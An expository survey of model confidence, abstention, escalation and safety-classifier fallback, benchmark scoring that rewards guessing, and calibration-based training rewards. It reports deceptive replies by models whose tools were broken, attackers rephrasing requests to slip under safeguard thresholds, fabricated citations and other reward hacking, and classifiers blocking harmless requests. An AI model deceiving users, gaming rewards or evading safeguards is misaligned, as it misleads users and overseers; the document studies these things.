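Declining is the easiest response to low confidence, but often the least helpful. Asking the user to clarify is often better, but it works only if the system detects that the request is ambiguous. On AbstentionBench, which includes underspecified and unanswerable questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

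Searching for a missing fact adds another source of error, because the search can fail. When their browsing tools were deliberately broken, o3 gave a deceptive reply 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking did so 11% of the time.

A system can also pass hard questions to a stronger model. Suppose a cheap model answers the 60 high-confidence questions in the example, and a model that costs ten times as much gets 30 of the other 40 right. The combined system answers every question with 78% accuracy and costs 500 units, compared with 1,000 for using the strong model throughout. Of those 500 units, 100 pay for running the cheap model on all the questions and 400 for running the strong one on 40. The saving depends on how well the cheap model ranks its own answers by how likely they are to be correct. Questions it gets wrong with high confidence are not passed to the stronger model.

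Passing cases to people is even slower and more expensive, and staff time usually limits how many they can review. If reviewers can check 40 cases in 100, the system should send them the 40 with the lowest confidence, whatever the scores are. Calibration matters only for estimating how many errors remain among the other 60.

### Weighting and stopping repeated samples

A system can also use more computation on the same model. In self-consistency, it samples several worked answers to one question and takes the most common final answer. Weighting each answer by its confidence can make this vote more accurate. If three samples give 1887 with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two give 1878 with 0.8 each, a plain vote chooses 1887, but a weighted vote chooses 1878 by 1.6 to 0.9.

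*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested weighted voting on nine models and four datasets. Weighted voting needed over 40% fewer samples on average to match the plain vote. The best-calibrated confidence signal was the least effective one for weighting. This can happen because calibration is measured across questions, while weighting helps only when right and wrong answers to the same question receive different scores. A signal that gives 0.7 to every answer on a moderately hard question could be perfectly calibrated and add nothing to the vote.

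A system can also use confidence to stop a weak attempt early. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged token-level confidence over successive stretches of a model's reasoning. The system used a few complete attempts to set a threshold, then abandoned any later attempt as soon as one stretch fell below it. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, this cut the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%. A version that filtered and weighted finished attempts raised accuracy from 97% to 99.9% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The test has only 30 questions, so the accuracy gain is worth about one question, and the saving in computation is the more substantial result. The method requires token probabilities, which most outside users of closed reasoning models cannot get.

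Agreement among the samples can serve as the confidence signal for selective prediction. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, self-consistency reached 83.9% accuracy at 30% coverage, while a method based on a network of linked probabilities reached 84.7%. The gap widened to 2.4 points at 50% coverage. The two methods disagreed on 21.6% of the examples and were right about equally often on those, so combining them may help.

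### GPT-5's router and what replaced it

GPT-5's router, which sent some questions to a slower reasoning model, was the most widely used escalation system of this kind. It ran before either model had answered, so it could not use agreement among samples or confidence in a finished answer. OpenAI trained it on measured correctness, when users switched models, and which responses they preferred. The last two don't directly measure whether an answer was right, since a user may switch models because a reply was slow or its tone was annoying.

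Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance after the August 2025 launch, and that many critics blamed the router. The router did increase the use of reasoning models. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that their use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Those figures don't show whether the extra reasoning went to the questions that needed it.

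OpenAI withdrew the router in stages (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). GPT-5.1 still had it in November 2025. On December 11, OpenAI ended automatic switching for users of the Free and Go plans, who then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. The change also stopped the router from sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models built to handle them. OpenAI justified this by citing the newer fast model's better scores on safety benchmarks.

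9to5Mac reported that in August 2026 OpenAI merged the fast and reasoning modes for Plus and Pro subscribers into one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for how much reasoning it does. In September, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for those plans too, but kept automatic switching for safety purposes.

Users now choose the amount of reasoning, and the models adjust their effort within that choice, which together replace the router. OpenAI described GPT-5.1's fast version, for example, as using light adaptive reasoning on tougher questions. Choosing the amount requires users to judge how hard a question is before they see an answer, and people who don't know a subject are often poor judges of that.

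### Claude Fable's fallback

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, instead hands over questions that seem dangerous to answer. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). When they flag one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and Anthropic tells the user. Fable might have answered correctly, but in these areas correct answers are what Anthropic is worried about. It therefore uses a less capable model, whereas an ordinary escalation system would send the question to a more capable one.

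The mechanism is still a score and a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two stages for cybersecurity. A probe of the model's activations screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Running the language model only on flagged traffic saves compute, as does passing only the hard questions to a strong model.

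A classifier with a lower threshold for blocking requests catches more harmful ones but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier might catch 99 of them and also block 3% of the harmless requests, about 30,000. At a higher threshold, it might catch 90 and block 1% of the harmless requests, about 10,000. Raising the threshold would therefore spare about 20,000 harmless requests and let nine more harmful ones through. At either setting, more than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

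Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards on the cautious side. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries, accepting many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though it stopped doing so within days. After a false positive in Anthropic's Cowork product, the chat stays on Opus until the user starts a new one.

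The trade-off also depends on whether users can see the fallback. Anthropic first planned to degrade Fable's answers on frontier model development without telling users, but reversed this within days after an outcry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". With an invisible safeguard, users also cannot tell whether a poor answer is a real failure or a deliberate one, a drawback that false-positive rates do not measure.

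Judging whether a request is dangerous is harder than judging whether an answer is correct, because attackers adapt. Someone seeking a working exploit can rephrase a request until its danger score drops below the threshold. This breaks the assumption behind any conformal guarantee, which is that future requests will resemble the sample used to set the threshold. Developers therefore rely on adversarial testing. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of outside attempts on Fable 5 in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards generally. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

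Fallback has its own, smaller drawback. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1's behaviour with fallback on, several measures were slightly worse because the older models that took over were less well aligned.

Later versions of Fable block fewer requests. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, had 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Biology requests now fall back to the newer Claude Opus 5.

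A drop in blocks can come from a higher threshold, a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, or a narrower definition of what to block. For Fable 5.1, at least part of the drop came from a narrower definition, since Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers also caught essentially all the harmful cybersecurity examples in Anthropic's own test, but a test with a near-perfect score can't show whether the next version is slightly worse. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, something other than the threshold changed, but block counts alone can't confirm that.

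## The argument that accuracy scoring teaches models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, attributes hallucinations (plausible false statements) in finished models partly to how tests are scored. According to the paper, pretraining leads models to make some false statements for purely statistical reasons. Most tests then give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a model with a good estimate of its chances of being right may score best by answering when those chances are poor. The paper argues that because developers optimise their models for these tests, the resulting models guess when uncertain.

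The paper appeared in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature the following April, and added an experiment on four frontier models.

### Why pretraining produces errors

The mathematical part of the argument links writing statements to classifying them. Any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by accepting those it gives a probability above some cut-off and rejecting the rest. The proof shows that if this classifier often misclassifies statements, a calibrated model must also write many false ones.

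Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones, and set the cut-off at 1/|E|. Half of the classifier's test consists of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half consists of false statements picked at random. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text.

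The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice the statement's share of the test, 1/(2|E|). The classifier can also reject true statements. If a fraction q of the training text falls below the cut-off, the classifier rejects all of it, which adds q/2 to its error rate on the test. A calibrated model also gives about q of its probability to statements below the cut-off. True statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest goes to false ones.

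For example, a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the birthday never appeared in training, the model has nothing to go on and gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test, so it gets half the test wrong. The bound on the model's error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a random guess.

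"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often such gaps arise using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next fact drawn from some source will be new is roughly the share of facts in the sample so far that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model never saw, and a calibrated model will get nearly all of those wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

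The full bound has correction terms. With N training examples, a share sr of facts seen once, and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, it holds with 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With perfect calibration, a share of 20% gives a bound of about 18% for 100 million birthday examples and about 8% for one million.

This theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since those appear many times in training text. It doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, because Kalai and colleagues expect real references to appear repeatedly too. They suggest that the network stores such facts poorly. A poor model can also fail where a pattern exists. Asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, probably because it receives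 text as tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished assistant. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, work through this case, in which δ is close to 1 and the bound therefore allows an error rate of zero. Pretraining keeps δ small for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would otherwise lower the loss. Post-training can change δ. The calibration that δ measures concerns how often the model writes a statement, so a model can lose this calibration by abstaining and still state accurate confidence in the answers it does give.

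### Tests that give abstention a zero

On an ordinary test, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, even when the model's best answer is a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday.

The paper reviews ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may score higher than "I don't know".

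OpenAI's post on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA. It also confirms the abstention rates inferred earlier from the system card. The last two rows below follow from the first three.

| SimpleQA, without web access | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy when answering | 46% | 24% |
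| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead if we count only the questions each model answered, or if each wrong answer loses a point. For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got two more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of one point, a system that never answered would score 0 and beat both models.

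### The penalty that matches a confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above 0 exactly when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold t, set L = t/(1 − t). The expected score then becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

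which is positive when p exceeds t and negative when it falls short.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer, t/(1 − t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The September 2025 version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of t = 0.75. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. The *Nature* version gives the correct penalty of 3.

In the running example, 48 of the 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9 are right, and 24 of the 40 at 0.6. At t = 0.75, answering everything would score 72 − 3 × 28 = −12. Answering only the first group scores 48 − 3 × 12 = 12, so the model gains by following the rule. At t = 0.85, the penalty for a wrong answer rises to about 5.7. The model still answers the first group because its stated confidence of 0.9 is above the threshold, but only 80% of those answers are right, so it loses about 20 points through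 overconfidence.

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Exams have long used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also proposes stating the penalty in each question, and doing so in benchmarks that developers already use, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of in new tests of hallucination.

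### Open-rubric tests

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions will be scored. With a hidden penalty, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and different penalties favour different models. If the question states the penalty, one model can score best at every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The 2025 paper calls this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

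The researchers examined whether a team that judged its work by such tests would adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell below gives the average score without the technique and then with it.

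| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

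The technique cuts errors, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy by 3 to 13 points (first column), so a team that looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 per error, it raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the penalty. Penalizing errors is therefore enough to reverse the incentive in this case.

Stating the rule raised the scores of all four models even without the technique, most of all for Grok 4, so the models did adjust when the question included the penalty for a mistake. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question asked for a best guess, which means that its abstentions had been lowering its score on the ordinary test.

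The gains of one or two points in the "no penalty, stated" column are weaker evidence because they don't come from abstaining. Abstaining makes no sense there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the stakes makes it abstain more often, but not nearly often enough.

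The paper also reports a rerun of the comparison between GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. When the question didn't state the scoring, GPT-5-mini was less accurate (16.0% against 20.6%) because o4-mini guessed more often. When the question asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%).

The authors acknowledge that open rubrics are limited because users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess too freely in ordinary conversation. The three categories of right, wrong and abstaining also don't cover hedged replies such as "probably 1878".

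### From test scores to behaviour

The step from benchmarks to the model's behaviour has the least direct support. In reinforcement learning, the developer can choose a reward that differs from any benchmark's scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes this training signal from the selection that happens when developers compare finished models. Reforming a benchmark changes the selection, but it affects training only if developers also train on that benchmark. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is used for both. Any reply without the right number scores zero, so training on it never rewards declining to answer. Developers can reward abstention directly, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

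Kalai and colleagues reply that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, so developers are reluctant to adopt a method that lowers accuracy. Their evidence is that developers publish results on these benchmarks, but this doesn't show how a company chooses between two candidate models. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so pressure to raise accuracy on that test can't have been decisive in that case.

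A direct test of the incentive account gave mixed results. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined invented references, which look as good as real ones to any grader who doesn't check them. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models, saved at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones. These results suggest that post-training can add errors as well as fail to remove those left by pretraining.

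Before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting. The results didn't show this, even after three more versions gave the study an 83% chance of detecting the expected effect. Post-trained models might just be following the instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and notes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The study was about rewards for answers that look well sourced, so even a positive result would have supported the claim about benchmark accuracy only indirectly.

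### Confidence signals, users and existing tests

The penalty rule depends on a model being able to estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that abstention needs an uncertainty signal when the model answers, and that token probabilities and stated confidence only partly agree. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.72 would answer everything at a threshold of t = 0.5 and nothing at t = 0.75, so the penalty would not help it learn which answers to withhold.

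The rerun of GPT-5-mini suggests that at least one model has a useful signal of when it is likely to be wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about six more right. Without that instruction, 43% of its answers were right, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI's post on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that knowing one's limits can be easier for a weaker model. In its example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident it is. But the negative scores at high penalties show that four of the strongest models of the time either lacked a good enough signal or failed to act on it.

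Users may not want the caution that these tests would reward. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued that people could soon get frustrated and leave if ChatGPT said it didn't know even 30% of the time, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. Xing's argument was about incentives and included no data on what users actually did. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA doesn't settle whether users would leave either, because the test's questions are not a sample of what people ask, and a deployed system can search the web.

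User preferences may also contribute to guessing. Leng and colleagues found that reward models trained on people's choices tend to give higher scores to confident replies. If they are right, human feedback would push models towards confident answers even if every benchmark penalised errors, so reforming the benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

Xing's other worry, that expressing uncertainty properly would raise computing costs, applies to some methods more than others. The technique in the Nature experiment generates two answers and a judgement for each question, which at least doubles the computation. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions without this procedure.

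Tests of factual knowledge that distinguish abstentions from errors existed before this argument appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes grading replies as correct, incorrect or "not attempted", and AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers. The argument's proponents reply that tests scoring only accuracy outnumber these. One extra test can correct a habit like opening every reply with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, but abstaining lowers a model's score on every accuracy test. Even SimpleQA's results are often reported as accuracy alone, which its creators did not intend.

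### Changes in scoring since 2025

Anthropic penalises wrong answers in one of its own evaluations. Horokh and Rizzo describe its 2026 "net score", which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues trace the measure to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The score rewards answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, whether the question concerns an obscure acronym or the load limit of a lift.

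That is a developer's measure of its own models. For public leaderboards, the review in the Nature article describes them as they stood in June 2025, so it can't show whether any changed later. One of the four, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating that year. Naboulsi notes that the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which the review did not cover, began in August 2026 to give zero to programming attempts identified as reward hacking, such as copying a reference solution from the web. This removes the gain from cheating, but an agent presumably also gets zero for reporting that it could not solve the task.

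## Training rewards for accurate stated confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not encourage a model to state its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p whether the model states a confidence of 10%, 70% or 100%. In practice, the stated confidence drifts upwards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward, and the model then stated 85% to 100% confidence on essentially every question they tried.

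Earlier work directly trained models to state their confidence. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence that matched its measured accuracy. In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rewarded a model according to how confident a listening model judged it to be, and Xu and colleagues used the Brier score as a reinforcement-learning reward. In 2025, Stangel and colleagues used a clipped logarithmic score as the reward.

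A model rewarded only for calibration can maximize the reward by giving an empty answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that already answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. When they applied the training only to the part of the output that discusses and states confidence, accuracy held at 62% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

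### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues call their own method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Each round of training works like this:

1. The model reasons in writing and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of what might be wrong, then a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. A program checks the answer and sets y to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
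4. The response earns R = y − (q − y)², plus a separate reward for following the required format.
5. After 32 responses to the same question, training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

Leaving the format reward aside, a right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

E[R] = p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

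The last term disappears only when q = p, so an honest confidence is the single best choice, and it earns p². (Any given answer is of course already right or wrong. Here p is the chance of its being right given what the model can work out.)

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is correct. It therefore also does best by giving its most likely answer. With three candidate answers at probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected rewards are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer with some chance of being right.

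### Why the logarithmic score can reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem an equally good choice. A right answer would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). With honest confidence, the expected total is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

When p, the probability that an answer is correct, is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, increasing it lowers the expected reward, because the slope of the expected reward, 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), is negative in that range.

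| Chance p that the answer is right | Correctness only | RLCR | RLCR with the squared error doubled | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With a logarithmic score, the expected total reward is negative until p, the chance that the answer is right, reaches about 0.65. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence, which scores zero. Doubling RLCR's squared-error penalty creates the same problem when p is below 0.5.

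Under a general condition given by Damani and colleagues, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the scoring rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one, at every confidence q. For the squared error, that difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough.

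One task was designed to trigger the problem. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With RLCR's reward, it kept predicting and was right 34% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The logarithmic score did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

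### RLCR's results

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with no post-training. One version trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of these questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the passages needed to answer them, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

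| Training | Accuracy, same domain (%) | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains (%) | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Before training (mathematics comparison) | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
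| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

Within the training domain, RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. In other domains, it roughly halved the error, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse. RLCR also improved discrimination. After HotpotQA training, its AUROC in other domains was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on correctness alone.

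A developer could instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues did this with another 7-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, the judge matched RLCR's calibration and ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). In other domains, its calibration was worse than RLCR's (ECE 0.33 against 0.25). This approach also requires running two large models.

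The gains were smaller on a newer model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for training on correctness alone.

### A comparison of reward functions

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues generalised the theory by letting the bonus for a right answer vary with confidence. Their reward is f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one, where f does not fall and g does not rise as c grows. Such a reward favours both honesty and effort if it meets two conditions:

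- c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 at every confidence c, so that a model gains nothing by moving away from its true probability;
- f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence, so that being right never pays less than being wrong.

Under RLCR's reward, a correct answer never scores lower than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. Both score 0 at zero confidence, and as confidence rises, the score for a correct answer increases while the score for a wrong one decreases. Doubling the squared-error penalty would break this property, because a correct answer at zero confidence would score −1 while a wrong one would still score 0. Adding the full logarithmic score would also break it, because a correct answer at zero confidence would score minus infinity.

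Tan and colleagues also prove that these rewards, apart from constants, are weighted averages of scores under the penalty t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers on tests. Each average covers every threshold t from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever t is below its confidence c. If all thresholds count equally, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives RLCR's reward exactly. RLCR therefore puts more weight on low thresholds, where wrong answers lose fewer points, so it punishes overconfidence less than equal weighting does. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.81 points under RLCR and 1.40 under equal weighting.

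The experiments used three small models, of which Qwen 2.5 3B had the most complete set. The table shows that model's accuracy, in percent, after training with each reward.

| Reward | Big-Math | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA, both key passages present | HotpotQA, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 66.8 | 40.6 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Equal weighting of thresholds | 66.8 | 26.4 | 61.1 | 19.2 |
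| RLCR with the squared error doubled | 67.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 63.4 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 66.6 | 43.3 | 62.7 | 20.9 |

The two rewards that fail the conditions lowered accuracy, which the theory allows. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model stopped giving right answers. On HotpotQA, doubling the squared error reduced the model's accuracy by about 15% when both passages were present and by more than half when both were missing. Models sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. A developer who tracked only average accuracy could miss that the model was giving up on some questions, particularly if it was improving on easy ones at the same time.

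A flawed reward does not always cause harm, though. Doubling the squared error made almost no difference on Big-Math, even on its hardest third, where about a third of answers were right. The researchers also tested a logarithmic score, converting stated confidences of 0 to 100 into values between about 0.005 and 0.995. This score was safe at a weight of 0.19 because a right answer with the lowest confidence still earns as much as a wrong one.

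Meeting the conditions did not guarantee good accuracy either. Equal weighting meets them, yet accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell from 42% to 26%. One possible reason is that, when p is small, an honest answer earns only about half as much as under RLCR, where it already earns little. With so little reward for trying, a small model may not learn the behaviour that is best in theory.

The logarithmic results conflict with those of Damani and colleagues, who trained on a similarly modified HotpotQA and saw no collapse. Their model was more than twice the size of Tan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that both size and data matter. The prompts also differed. Tan and colleagues told their model how confidence affected its score and to maximise it, which may have made the loophole easier to find. Neither team varied these factors one at a time.

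Among the rewards in the table, RLCR had the lowest calibration error on Big-Math, at 0.024, compared with 0.317 for correctness alone. That average combines underconfidence on easy problems with overconfidence on hard ones. On the easiest third of problems, the RLCR model was right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 50%. This is what one would expect of a model whose confidence matches its accuracy on average but only partly reflects how hard each problem is. Someone who uses it mainly for hard problems would still find it overconfident.

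### RL-ARC: a separate confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee added a second number in October 2026. In RL-ARC, the model states a confidence c_r that its reasoning is sound as well as a confidence c_a that its answer is right. The reward is RLCR's, less a further penalty:

- λ₁(c_a − c_r)² if the answer is right, which discourages high confidence in an answer whose reasoning the model doubts;
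- λ₂c_r² if the answer is wrong, which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

They trained three models on mathematics and tested them there and on six tests of other reasoning and factual knowledge.

| Model and reward | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other domains (%) | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9 | 0.40 | 47.6 | 0.50 |
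| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8 | 0.22 | 46.0 | 0.20 |
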